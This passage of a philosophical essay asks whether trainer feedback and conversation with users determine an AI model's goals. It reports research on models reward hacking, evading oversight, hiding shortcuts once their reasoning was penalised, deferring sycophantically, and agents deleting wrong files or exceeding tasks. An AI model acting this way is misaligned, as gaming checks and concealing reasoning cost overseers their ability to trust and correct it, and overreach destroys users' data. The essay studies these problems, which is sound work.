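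The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten earlier rounds but none of the discussions. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen, so they could learn much of a code by watching. They also asked about terms in their instructions, with questions such as "P7?". They asked less often about terms whose meaning they could work out from the parts. Seeing more rounds did not reduce questions about terms with no meaningful parts.

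This gives some support to Verheggen's view that someone who only watches will struggle to interpret a language. But it concerns how a newcomer learns what a term means, and "P7" already had a meaning for the agent that used it. The agents had also used English to agree on their codes. Verheggen allows that someone who already has a language can invent and define a word alone, so the experiment does not show that the agents needed each other for their new terms to have a meaning.

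### What two AI systems can fix for each other

Two AI systems can agree on signals for differences that both can already detect, either by trial and error, as in the referential games, or by discussing them in a language they already have. If they receive different views of the same thing, they may also learn to ignore details that only one of them receives. But they have no reason to separate two features that always occur together in their task, even if people care a great deal about the difference.

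Suppose one agent writes programs and another reviews them, and both see only the results of automatic tests. They could always agree about whether a program was "finished" while using the word for any program that passed its tests. A third agent with the same test results would agree with them. An agent that ran the programs the way users do could disagree, because some programs that passed would crash. The first two agents might then learn to use "finished" only for programs that worked. The reviewer could also have learned this without a new partner, by running the programs itself.

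## What feedback from trainers settles about a model's goals

A trainer who runs a program can notice a crash that doesn't show up in the test results. Whether her judgement helps make working software the model's goal depends on how that judgement reaches the model.

### The trainer, the model and the thing judged

Preference training usually uses a second network, called the reward model, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. Workers rank a model's answers by criteria such as truthfulness and harmlessness, and developers train the reward model to predict how people would rank any answer. The developers then adjust the first model's weights so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

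Training a model on feedback is a little like Davidson's example of the teacher who rewards a child for saying "table". The trainer plays the teacher's role and the model plays the child's, but it is harder to say what plays the table's. The teacher can compare the child's word with the table, which is separate from the word and visible to them both. When a trainer judges a program the model wrote, the program is both the model's response and the thing she is judging. An answer about kettles is about something separate from the answer itself, but usually only the trainer has ever dealt with a kettle. An agent that runs its own programs during training is closer to the child, because a crash can affect the agent and the trainer separately.

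The child also sees the teacher's reaction and can respond to it. In preference training, the trainer's judgement is one of thousands used to train a reward model, which software then uses to change the model's weights. The model cannot respond to her judgement, so the trainer never learns that she misread the program.

Sometimes no person judges the model's answer. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes training in which a language model judged how severe Grok's undesirable behaviour was and lowered the reward accordingly. People chose which behaviour counted as undesirable but did not respond to each instance.

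On Verheggen's account, preference training can't give a model's words or thoughts definite content, because trainer and model can't dispute anything with each other. Fergestad might give it some role, since he thinks approval and correction begin, but don't complete, the process by which a child's words and thoughts acquire content. Preference training could still change a model's goal or help people discover it.

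### What a choice between two answers reveals

Developers often assume that trainers choose between answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from statistics. Let *r*(A) be a number for how good answer A is by the trainer's standard. Then the chance that she prefers A to B is:

> *P*(A over B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If the answers are equally good, the chance of choosing A is one half. If A is better by 2 units, the chance is about 0.88, so the formula allows for some careless choices.

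Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If we add 100 to the reward of every answer to a prompt, the formula predicts the same choices, so no number of comparisons could reveal the change. The unit of reward is also arbitrary unless we know how careful the trainer is. A trainer who cares twice as much about the difference but is twice as careless will choose the same way as the original trainer.

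These ambiguities resemble the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which differ in their zero point and unit, and they mostly don't matter when choosing among answers to one prompt. A more serious ambiguity is that two reward functions can rank every pair of answers that trainers have compared the same way but rank other pairs differently. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows more generally that several reward functions can often fit even an infinite amount of data equally well.

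### Ten pairs of programs

Suppose a company wants to know whether its trainer's choices reflect the reward "the software works" or the reward "the reviewer approves", where the reviewer approves of whatever looks good on a quick reading. It prepares ten pairs of programs, each with an untidy program A that works and a polished-looking program B that crashes. The first reward scores A 2 units higher than B, and the second scores B 2 units higher than A.

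The trainer runs both programs and picks A. That choice had a probability of about 0.88 on the first reward and 0.12 on the second. The ratio between these is exactly e², or about 7.4. If she picks A in all ten pairs, and her choices are independent, we multiply the ratios:

> (e²)¹⁰ = e²⁰ ≈ 485 million

So the evidence favours "the software works" by 485 million to one. With one careless choice, making nine choices of A and one of B, the evidence would still favour it by e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million to one.

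Suppose that the trainer only reads the programs, and that the crashing program in each pair reads just as well as the working one. Even if she cares a great deal about working software, she can't tell which program works, so she picks at random. A trainer who cared only about how programs read would also pick at random. Each choice therefore has a probability of one half under either hypothesis about what she wants, and the ratio stays at 1 no matter how many choices she makes.

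The problem is worse if the developers assume that she could see which program worked. They would then expect her to pick the working one about 88 per cent of the time. If she picked it in five pairs out of ten, they would calculate odds of about 77 to one that she didn't care whether software worked. If she picked program B every time because it was more polished, her ten choices would favour "the reviewer approves" by a factor of e²⁰, even though she might have chosen differently if she had run the programs.

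Real preference data contain some of this error. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake to a correct one. In those cases, a model that learned to please users instead of informing them would have learned what the rankings rewarded.

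### A perfect reward and the wrong goal

The ten pairs are evidence about the trainer. Even if they prove that she wants working software, it doesn't follow that the model she trains will have the same goal.

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this gap with a video game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A character starts at the left of a level, gets past obstacles and earns a reward by touching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the trained agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent was still good at jumping over obstacles, so it hadn't simply broken down.

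The feedback in this experiment contained no mistakes, since the game rewarded the agent only for getting the coin. But an agent that headed for the end of the level would have earned the same rewards as one that sought the coin, so the rewards did not favour either goal. When the researchers moved the coin in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels, the failure became much less common. Feedback can therefore change what an agent pursues if training includes cases where the alternative goals lead to different rewards.

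We also can't tell from the moved coin exactly what the agent was pursuing. It might have been heading for the end wall, or just moving right wherever it could. To find out which, the researchers would need levels where the wall was somewhere else.

Language models take far more complicated actions than this agent, but their training leaves similar gaps. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models on examples of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut the developers didn't intend. All the examples involved only minor harm, but successful hacking on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 per cent. In another test, they trained only on tasks without oversight, and hacking that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 per cent.

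The examples could have taught the models to take shortcuts only when little was at stake or nobody was watching, but the models evidently learned something broader. However, the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may have learned a pattern specific to such tasks rather than a general aim of getting high scores.

A model's written reasoning can help us choose between such descriptions. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gives an example from a coding task that could not be completed properly. The model's reasoning covered whether there might be hidden tests and what they would catch. A programmer who wanted working software might also think about hidden tests but would have less reason to ask whether they would catch a shortcut.

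We should still be careful about inferring a goal of passing tests. *Why do models task game*, which mainly examines DeepSeek v4 Pro, suggests that a general propensity to "bullshit" might explain why different kinds of bad behaviour go together. A model with that propensity need not be aiming to pass each test. The paper also suggests the developer's priorities as another possible common cause.

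Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. We would expect this drop if the models had come to aim at doing the task, but also if they had come to avoid the kinds of cheating that developers look for. Cheating rates would be better evidence of the models' aims if they came from tasks where a model had good reason to think that nobody could detect a shortcut.

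### A penalty on written reasoning

Google accidentally ran something close to a test of this problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

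During training, language about hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26 per cent more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

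When training began, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts in its reasoning, so a penalty on mentions must have looked like a penalty on shortcuts. A model could avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. In this run, training reduced the mentions but not the signs of shortcuts. Google also ran a comparison in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although the run was small and not part of any production model.

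The result shows that feedback can remove evidence about a goal while leaving the behaviour in place. After such training, an interpreter who finds no mention of shortcuts in the model's reasoning has less reason to conclude that the model took none. The result doesn't show that the model had acquired a goal of hiding its shortcuts, because training can make certain words rarer in a model's reasoning without giving the model any view about who might read them.

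### Functions that feedback might give a model

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback not only changes a model's behaviour but can also help make its internal states refer to things in the world. If they are right, preference training could be part of what determines what a model's goals are about, even without any dispute between trainer and model.

In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the signals and starts answering in place of one of the castaways. It has never seen a coconut, and its messages about coconuts seem to have only the meaning the castaways read into them. A language model appears to be in the octopus's position.

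Coelho Mollo and Millière answer with two conditions that they draw from mainstream theories of mental representation:

1. The state must carry information about the thing, because the thing affects it directly or through a chain of causes.
2. Learning or selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to edges in front of the animal, and evolution preserved them because they do. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it has failed at its function, so it has misrepresented what is there. The cell's evolutionary history makes this error possible without the second creature that Davidson thought was required.

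Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider whether content could come from speakers working out a shared use of words. They reject the idea because speakers can share content only if their own representations already have some, so conversation can't be where content first comes from. Verheggen accepts this circularity because she thinks no theory can explain meaning in other terms, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière think a theory of content must do so.

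A language model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text, much as most of us know about enriched uranium only from others. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to preference training. If workers rank answers partly by whether they are true, the model's success depends on facts outside the text. The model thereby acquires the function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. It need not succeed very often to have this function, just as the state that makes a prey animal flee represents a predator even though the animal may flee from many harmless noises.

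Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees with them about which kind of connection to the world matters but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

One difficulty is that feedback rewards truth only through the workers' opinions. If most workers believe that people use only a tenth of their brains, an answer that repeats this myth will rank well, and a state that tracked what workers believe would earn more reward than one that tracked the truth. The distance problem arises again here, because the truth influences the workers' beliefs, the beliefs influence the rankings, and the rankings influence the reward, so we have to ask which of these the state has the function of tracking. We could choose the truth because the developers' instructions asked for it, but then we would be relying on the developers' intentions, as we relied on the manufacturer's intentions for the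 thermostat.

Careful workers would reduce the difficulty. If they check many answers to questions where popular belief is wrong, states that track the truth will do better than states that track popular belief. But a state that tracked what a careful worker would approve of would do just as well as one that tracked the truth.

### From true statements to goals

Another difficulty is that Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is about factual statements. They discuss SayCan, in which a language model turns a request for an apple into steps a robot can carry out, such as finding the apple and picking it up. These steps are goals, so, like desires, they succeed when the world changes to fit them. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that goals may have a more complicated standard of success, but leave the idea for further investigation.

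We could try to extend their account by saying that a state's goal is whatever result explains why training preserved that state. Training preserved the video game agent's habit of running to the right because the habit led to the coin. On this extended account, the agent's goal was the coin all along, and it was malfunctioning when it ran past the coin.

That may be a reasonable thing to say about its function. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it. But we would better predict where the agent would go next by supposing that it was heading for the end of the level. So on this kind of account, an assistant's goal could be working software even if the assistant kept exploiting tests.

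In a later post about the finished paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that the contents of a model's states are partly or wholly "alien". A model might track features that matter for reward or prediction without dividing the world up as people do. Its goal might then be something that has no name in English but coincided in training with both working software and passing tests. A reader, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers until they behave successfully, and asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that some controllers represent things, since they don't think representation requires understanding or a mind. But then a system could have states with content without being a thinker of the kind that interested Davidson.

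### Where feedback fits among theories of model meaning

*Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) places Coelho Mollo and Millière's view among five standard positions on what language models understand. It distinguishes inferential meaning, which is how expressions relate to one another, from referential meaning, which is how they relate to things. Someone who knows that buying a car implies buying a vehicle understands some of the inferential meaning of "car", but might not recognise a car in the street.

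| Position | Inferential meaning? | Referential meaning? | What reference depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | |
| Inference only | Yes | No | |
| Mapping | Yes | Yes | A structure inside the model that resembles the world's |
| Communicative chains | Yes | Yes | Links through other speakers to the things they talked about |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on feedback | Interaction with people who give feedback |

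Søgaard thinks that the mapping view and the communicative-chain view are each right about some concepts. The relations between colours may be enough to fix what colour words are about, but what a proper name refers to depends more on who passed it on. He therefore defends a sixth position that combines the two views and applies to all language models, whether or not they have had feedback.

Søgaard objects to the chatbots-only view by imagining a model already so good that feedback leaves all its weights unchanged. On the chatbots-only view, a copy that went through the feedback would have words that refer to things, while an identical copy that didn't would not. Since developers constantly copy models and save earlier versions, Søgaard thinks this leads to absurd results.

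A defender could accept this result, as Davidson accepted a similar one about Swampman. They could add that feedback still played a role for the first copy, even though it left the weights unchanged, because it would have altered them if the answers had been worse. Natural selection can likewise preserve an organ without changing it.

So the identical models don't refute the view. But knowing which copy had feedback would not help anyone predict what either will do, because both will exploit the same tests.

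### Letting the model ask

Rankings give a model no way to check what a trainer meant by them. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues proposed a two-way scheme in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone values from what she does. In the cooperative version, a person and a robot play a game in which they receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Both can get more reward if she acts in ways that teach the robot and the robot treats her actions as teaching.

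In an example from Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), Harriet values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.52, so that she slightly prefers paperclips. If she were working alone she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, instead of one of each, worth 1. But if the robot takes two paperclips as a sign that she strongly prefers them, it will make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52, or about 47.8. If she makes one of each, and the robot infers that she values them about equally, it will make 50 of each, and the total will be 51. So she should make one of each. She should switch to two paperclips only when:

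> 92θ > 51, which means θ > 0.554 or so

Harriet's interaction with the robot is closer to triangulation than ranking is, because the two deal with the same objects and each responds to what the other does or would do. Her choice to make one of each kind of object even signals that she values the two kinds about equally, which it would not do if she worked alone.

But the game only gives the robot evidence of what Harriet wants. It doesn't settle what she wants, because θ was 0.52 before she made anything. Nor does it settle what the robot's goal is about, since its designers gave it the goal of serving Harriet's values, whatever they turned out to be. Verheggen would also notice that only the robot can be wrong about θ, because Harriet's judgment is always final, as the solitaire's is about her bush.

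Questions can still supply evidence missing from rankings. An assistant might ask the reviewer whether a program counts as finished if it passes every test but crashes when the network fails. She may never have compared two programs that differed in this way, and her answer would move the ratio away from 1. But the assistant would see a reason to ask only if it already treated working software and passing tests as different possible goals. If its designers gave it a list of possible rewards that didn't distinguish them, it could not learn the difference from her answer.

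The list of possible goals can be very long. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without knowing which house they wanted. People who worked with the assistant needed fewer actions to finish. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, but the researchers had decided in advance that every goal would be an arrangement of blocks.

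The reviewer might also have no settled view about whether a program that crashes when the network fails is finished. The assistant's question could then lead her to form one, and the exchange would be more like the two pickers' argument about what to call their bush. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning doesn't cover this case because it assumes the person's values are fixed from the start. Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that once values can change, a system may do better by influencing them. An assistant could persuade the reviewer that a few crashes don't matter, and her approval would then not be evidence that the assistant had been aiming at working software.

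## What conversation with users settles after training

A user who corrects a released model usually changes the text in its context but not its weights. This can still change its behaviour a great deal. But if conversation helps to fix what an assistant's goals are about, it has to do so through that text, which is usually gone when the next session starts.

### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up" a folder. The folder holds this year's budget, last year's budget, a few contracts and some charts that a program redraws whenever she opens the budget. She could be asking for at least four things:

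- *Temporary*: delete only files that a program can make again.
- *Replaced*: delete any file that has a newer version.
- *Unused*: delete any file that nobody has opened for a year.
- *Sort*: move the files into subfolders and delete nothing.

The agent deletes the charts and last year's budget, which nobody has opened for fourteen months. The user doesn't mind losing the charts, but objects that she needs the old budget for her taxes. The agent replies that it thought the new budget had replaced the old one. They agree that it should delete only files that a program can regenerate, and it restores the old budget from a backup.

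What the user asked for and what the agent was aiming at are separate questions, and the exchange narrows them at different points.

| Event | Readings left for the user's request | Readings left for the agent's aim |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | All four | All four |
| The agent deletes the charts and the old budget | All four | *Replaced*, *unused* |
| The user objects, but only about the budget | *Temporary*, *replaced* | *Replaced*, *unused* |
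| The agent explains the deletion | *Temporary*, *replaced* | *Replaced* |
| They agree | *Temporary* | *Temporary*, from now on |

The user's objection doesn't rule out *replaced*, because she might think that one year's budget can't replace another's. Each elimination also depends on what we assume about beliefs. If the agent had wrongly believed that a program could regenerate the old budget, it might have been aiming at *temporary* all along. The agent's explanation helps us only if it is accurate.

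The agreement doesn't settle everything. A program might be able to remake some file, but only by running for a week. The two of them haven't discussed such files, and the user may have no view about them, just as she may have had no view about old budgets until she lost one.

The clearest effect of the argument with the user is causal, since the agent would delete old budgets before it and won't afterwards. The agent's earlier aim seems to have been definite enough to pick out the old budget without any dispute with this user. Verheggen could answer that this is only a disposition to delete certain files, and that it counts as an aim only if the agent has the concept of one file replacing another. She thinks having that concept requires earlier disputes with someone.

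### What the next session inherits

Without memory, the agent starts the next session with the same weights and none of the earlier conversation. If the user makes the same request, the agent is as likely to delete the old budget as it was the first time. Only the user remembers the earlier session, and she may word her request more carefully.

If the agent has memory, the result depends on which note the software saved. The note "Delete only files that a program can make again" would preserve the agreement with the user. "Keep old budgets" would protect the budget but still let the agent delete an old contract that has a newer version.

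The user could also have typed the first note herself without any argument, or pasted in a transcript of an argument that never took place. Researchers do something similar in experiments. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the models write the last reply again, so that they were continuing exchanges that had never happened.

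A model that receives the same text cannot tell a real argument with a user from a forged one. If only the real argument can give an agent's goal a particular content, nothing the agent does will reveal the difference. Davidson could accept this, as he did for Swampman. But a user who only wants to keep her budget has no reason to care whether the argument in the agent's transcript was real.

### How often models ask

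The user would have avoided the argument if the agent had asked which files to delete. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested coding agents on 69 tasks of this kind, such as deleting stale branches of a project's code. They worded each task in 32 ways, some naming the target exactly and others using phrases like "the old one". They also switched off the step in which the software asks permission for each command. In 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the system, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. The agents were only slightly less likely to act when the wording placed the task on a live or shared system.

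Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, used a language model to label the turns in two collections of chats between people and OpenAI models, and in a third where a person played the assistant. The models asked for clarification in 2 per cent of their turns, while users clarified in 6 per cent of theirs. Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models did, compared with 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did.

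The people who played the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2 per cent of their turns, so the models asked no less often than people did. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 per cent of their turns with models, compared with 3 per cent with people. The comparison is rough because the collections covered somewhat different tasks, but it suggests that the models asked too rarely given how often they misunderstood.

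In 45 per cent of turns, the models gave the user more than she wanted instead of asking what she meant. The human assistants did so in 5 per cent. This can work in a chat, because the user can ignore what she doesn't need. But if an agent is told to "clean up" and the request could mean four different things, it can't resolve the ambiguity by doing all four.

More recent models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 did ask, its first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through its actions. By then, an agent might already have made a serious mistake, such as deleting a budget file.

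Models' questions are also often about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with simulated users who made requests in their own words. Only 24 per cent of the agents' 609 questions were about something the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to make up for what users had left out.

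In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents' performance depends on what kind of information a request leaves out. When the goal was missing, agents finished only 13.8 per cent of tasks, partly because some stopped to ask. When a restriction was missing, such as which data the agent must not open, they finished 77.5 per cent but respected the restriction in only 4.7 per cent of runs. We can hardly blame an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it. *Temporary* and *replaced* differ over a restriction of this kind, namely which files to leave alone. Agents rarely ask about that, so the owner of the folder is likely to discover the difference only after the deletion.

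### A task that arrives in pieces

Even when a user supplies the missing details, a model may fail to combine them. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. In one problem, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The user adds in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

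Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39 per cent lower when the models received an instruction one piece at a time than when they received it all at once. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, the models kept about 95 per cent of their original scores. Most of the drop therefore came from giving the details one at a time rather than from how the researchers had worded them.

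The models tended to guess at missing details, give a full answer too soon and then rely on it. The best and worst runs of the same instruction differed by an average of 50 points out of 100. It can be hard to say that a model has one definite understanding of the request before a conversation like this ends, because another run of the same model might have reached a different one.

Later models still have the problem. On a scale from 0 to 1, Li, Li and colleagues measured a loss of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. They also took 157 conversations that had ended in a wrong answer and replaced the model's earlier replies, one at a time, with "Acknowledged". In 48.4 per cent of these conversations, at least one such replacement led to a right answer. But replacing all the earlier replies made the results worse on programming tasks, so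 earlier replies can also contain work that later replies depend on.

Laban and colleagues suggest that long replies make it harder for a model to tell the user's requirements from its own earlier assumptions. Two people arguing about a bush have to keep track of who claimed what. If an agent treats its own guess that old budgets are rubbish as something the user said, the user will have to argue against a view the agent has attributed to her.

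Training can reduce the problem. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to hold back or ask until they had every detail, then answer as if they had received all the details at once. This recovered 75 to 100 per cent of the lost performance on mathematics problems, so the models had evidently been able to solve them all along. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, likewise blame a gap between what users intend and how models interpret them, rather than a lack of ability.

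### A partner that gives way

If an agent agrees with every objection, the user cannot test her objections by arguing with it. This matters little when the question is what she meant by "clean up", since she is usually the best judge of that, but it matters more once they have agreed on what the agent should delete.

Suppose the user then tells the agent to delete a log, adding that the program can make it again. The agent has read the program and found that it can't. If the agent points this out, she may discover that she was wrong about the log. Verheggen thinks a second person makes this kind of correction possible. If the agent deletes the log to please her, "can make again" applies, in their conversation, to whatever she thinks it applies to.

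Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how easily models change their stated positions. One model spent ten rounds trying to persuade another about moral dilemmas and whether to answer risky requests. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 per cent of cases when the persuader relied on information, 65.7 per cent when it appealed to empathy and 64.4 per cent when it appealed to the views of prominent people. A model that was weighing reasons should have found information much more persuasive than the views of prominent people.

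Claude 4 Sonnet was harder to persuade. It changed its position in 27.2 per cent of cases when the persuader used information and in 15.1 per cent when the persuader appealed to prominent people. A model also couldn't settle these questions by observation, whereas an agent can inspect the log.

A model can change its position without deferring to anyone. Grok 4 switched sides on 27.2 per cent of political questions after reading long texts, although nobody was trying to persuade it. In such cases the user might not notice the change, let alone know why it happened.

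Gvoždiak (2025), in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, argues that users have to create the conditions for understanding both for the model and for themselves. To the extent this is true, the user does the work of both interpreters.

### The weights, the instance and the character

"The agent" could refer to the weights, one running instance of the model, or the character the model presents, such as Claude. If content depends on history, we need to know which of these has the relevant history.

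The weights produced every reply in the argument about the folder, but the argument did not change them. The instance took part in the argument, which affects its later actions, but the instance ends with the session. The character appears again in the next session and in many others at the same time, but it will act on the agreement only if a note or further training passes the agreement on.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers the view that a character belongs to the model and persists across its instances. One problem is that two instances of the same character can hold contradictory beliefs at the same time. The paper suggests that the instances could be branches of one mind, and that this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person who changes her mind can often remember her earlier view and compare it with her new one. Two branches can't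 compare their views unless software passes text between them, so they may never get to argue about their disagreement or settle it.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give some reason to focus on the instance. They asked models 16 questions about each of 500 patients, some about the probability that the patient had chronic kidney disease and others about whether to test for it, and ran similar experiments on a party game and on forecasts of social science results. For each case, they used some of a model's answers to infer a single number, which they treated as the model's degree of belief and used to predict the remaining answers. This worked well for the most capable models. They also let a model reason, questioned several copies that shared the reasoning, and found that its beliefs had changed as it reasoned. An instance can therefore have a belief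 that we would not find by questioning the model afresh. The experiment was about beliefs, but an aim that emerged from an argument with a user could belong to an instance in the same way.

Asking the model what it is would not settle which thing has the goal. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes training models to use "I" for their weights, a single instance, a whole family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. If developers can choose what a model calls "I", its answer is poor evidence.

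The character also depends on the text the model is given. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave models one-sentence instructions before a survey about human nature, morality and society. Telling a model that it was a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes changed more of its answers than telling it that it was a philosopher.

### One model and many users

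Millions of users may correct the same model in different ways. When they say "clean up", one wants *temporary*, another wants *replaced* and a third wants *sort*. These corrections need not conflict, because each affects only that user's sessions. The model's weights might support a general tendency to do whatever the current user means by "clean up", much as a barista can serve each regular customer a different drink when they ask for "the usual". None of the three users would then have made *temporary* or *replaced* the goal of the model as a whole.

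Users may also differ about whether an agent has finished. In an example from Li, Cao and colleagues, the task was to send a job offer, and the simulated user had asked to confirm a fixed price first. The agent stopped before sending the offer. It failed the automatic check, but the user gave it five out of five.

The differences can disappear if developers later pool the corrections to train a new model. Suppose 70 per cent of users want to keep old budgets and 30 per cent want to delete them. If *r*(keep) and *r*(delete) are the rewards for the two actions, the Bradley-Terry formula gives:

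> *r*(keep) − *r*(delete) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The formula treats the users as one trainer with a mild preference for keeping old budgets, even though each user may have been quite certain. A model trained to earn the higher reward would keep old budgets for everyone, including the 30 per cent who wanted them gone, unless the training data also showed which users wanted what.

### Telling actions from words

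We usually check what people believe and want by comparing their words with their actions. If a man says his old papers are precious but uses them to light the fire, we doubt him. In a text-only chat, a model only produces text. If that text includes a promise to delete only temporary files, there is no deletion to compare with the promise.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that attributing beliefs and intentions to language models is especially hard in simple conversations. They compare the problem with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. We could test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Similarly, a chatbot that apologises for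 a mistake may have changed its aim, or it may be producing the kind of sentence that usually follows a complaint. Questioning it further only produces more sentences, which could be explained in the same two ways.

Smith and colleagues also point out that a change of context can alter what a model seems to believe. A model that contradicts what it told another user may therefore be honest both times. If an agent promises to keep old budgets, then deletes one in a later session where it has no record of the promise, it has not necessarily lied.

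Tools make the comparison easier, because a deleted file is gone regardless of what the agent tells the user. But even a deletion begins as text, a command that other software carries out. If that software were not connected, the same command would delete nothing.

Experiments don't always separate what a model says from what it does. Geng and colleagues counted as behaviour both a model's choice of tools and its answers about what it would do. By this measure, debate changed Claude 4 Sonnet's behaviour in 40.0 per cent of cases but its stated beliefs in only 24.9 per cent. It is unclear which figure better reflects what the model believed. The decisions that Smolin and Wilder predicted were also answers to questions, so their result shows that a model's answers are consistent with each other, but not that its actions would be consistent with them.

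The agent in the folder is easier to test. It might agree to delete only files that a program can regenerate, then knowingly delete an old contract in the same session because a newer version exists. In that case, the argument has changed what the agent tells the user but not its goal.
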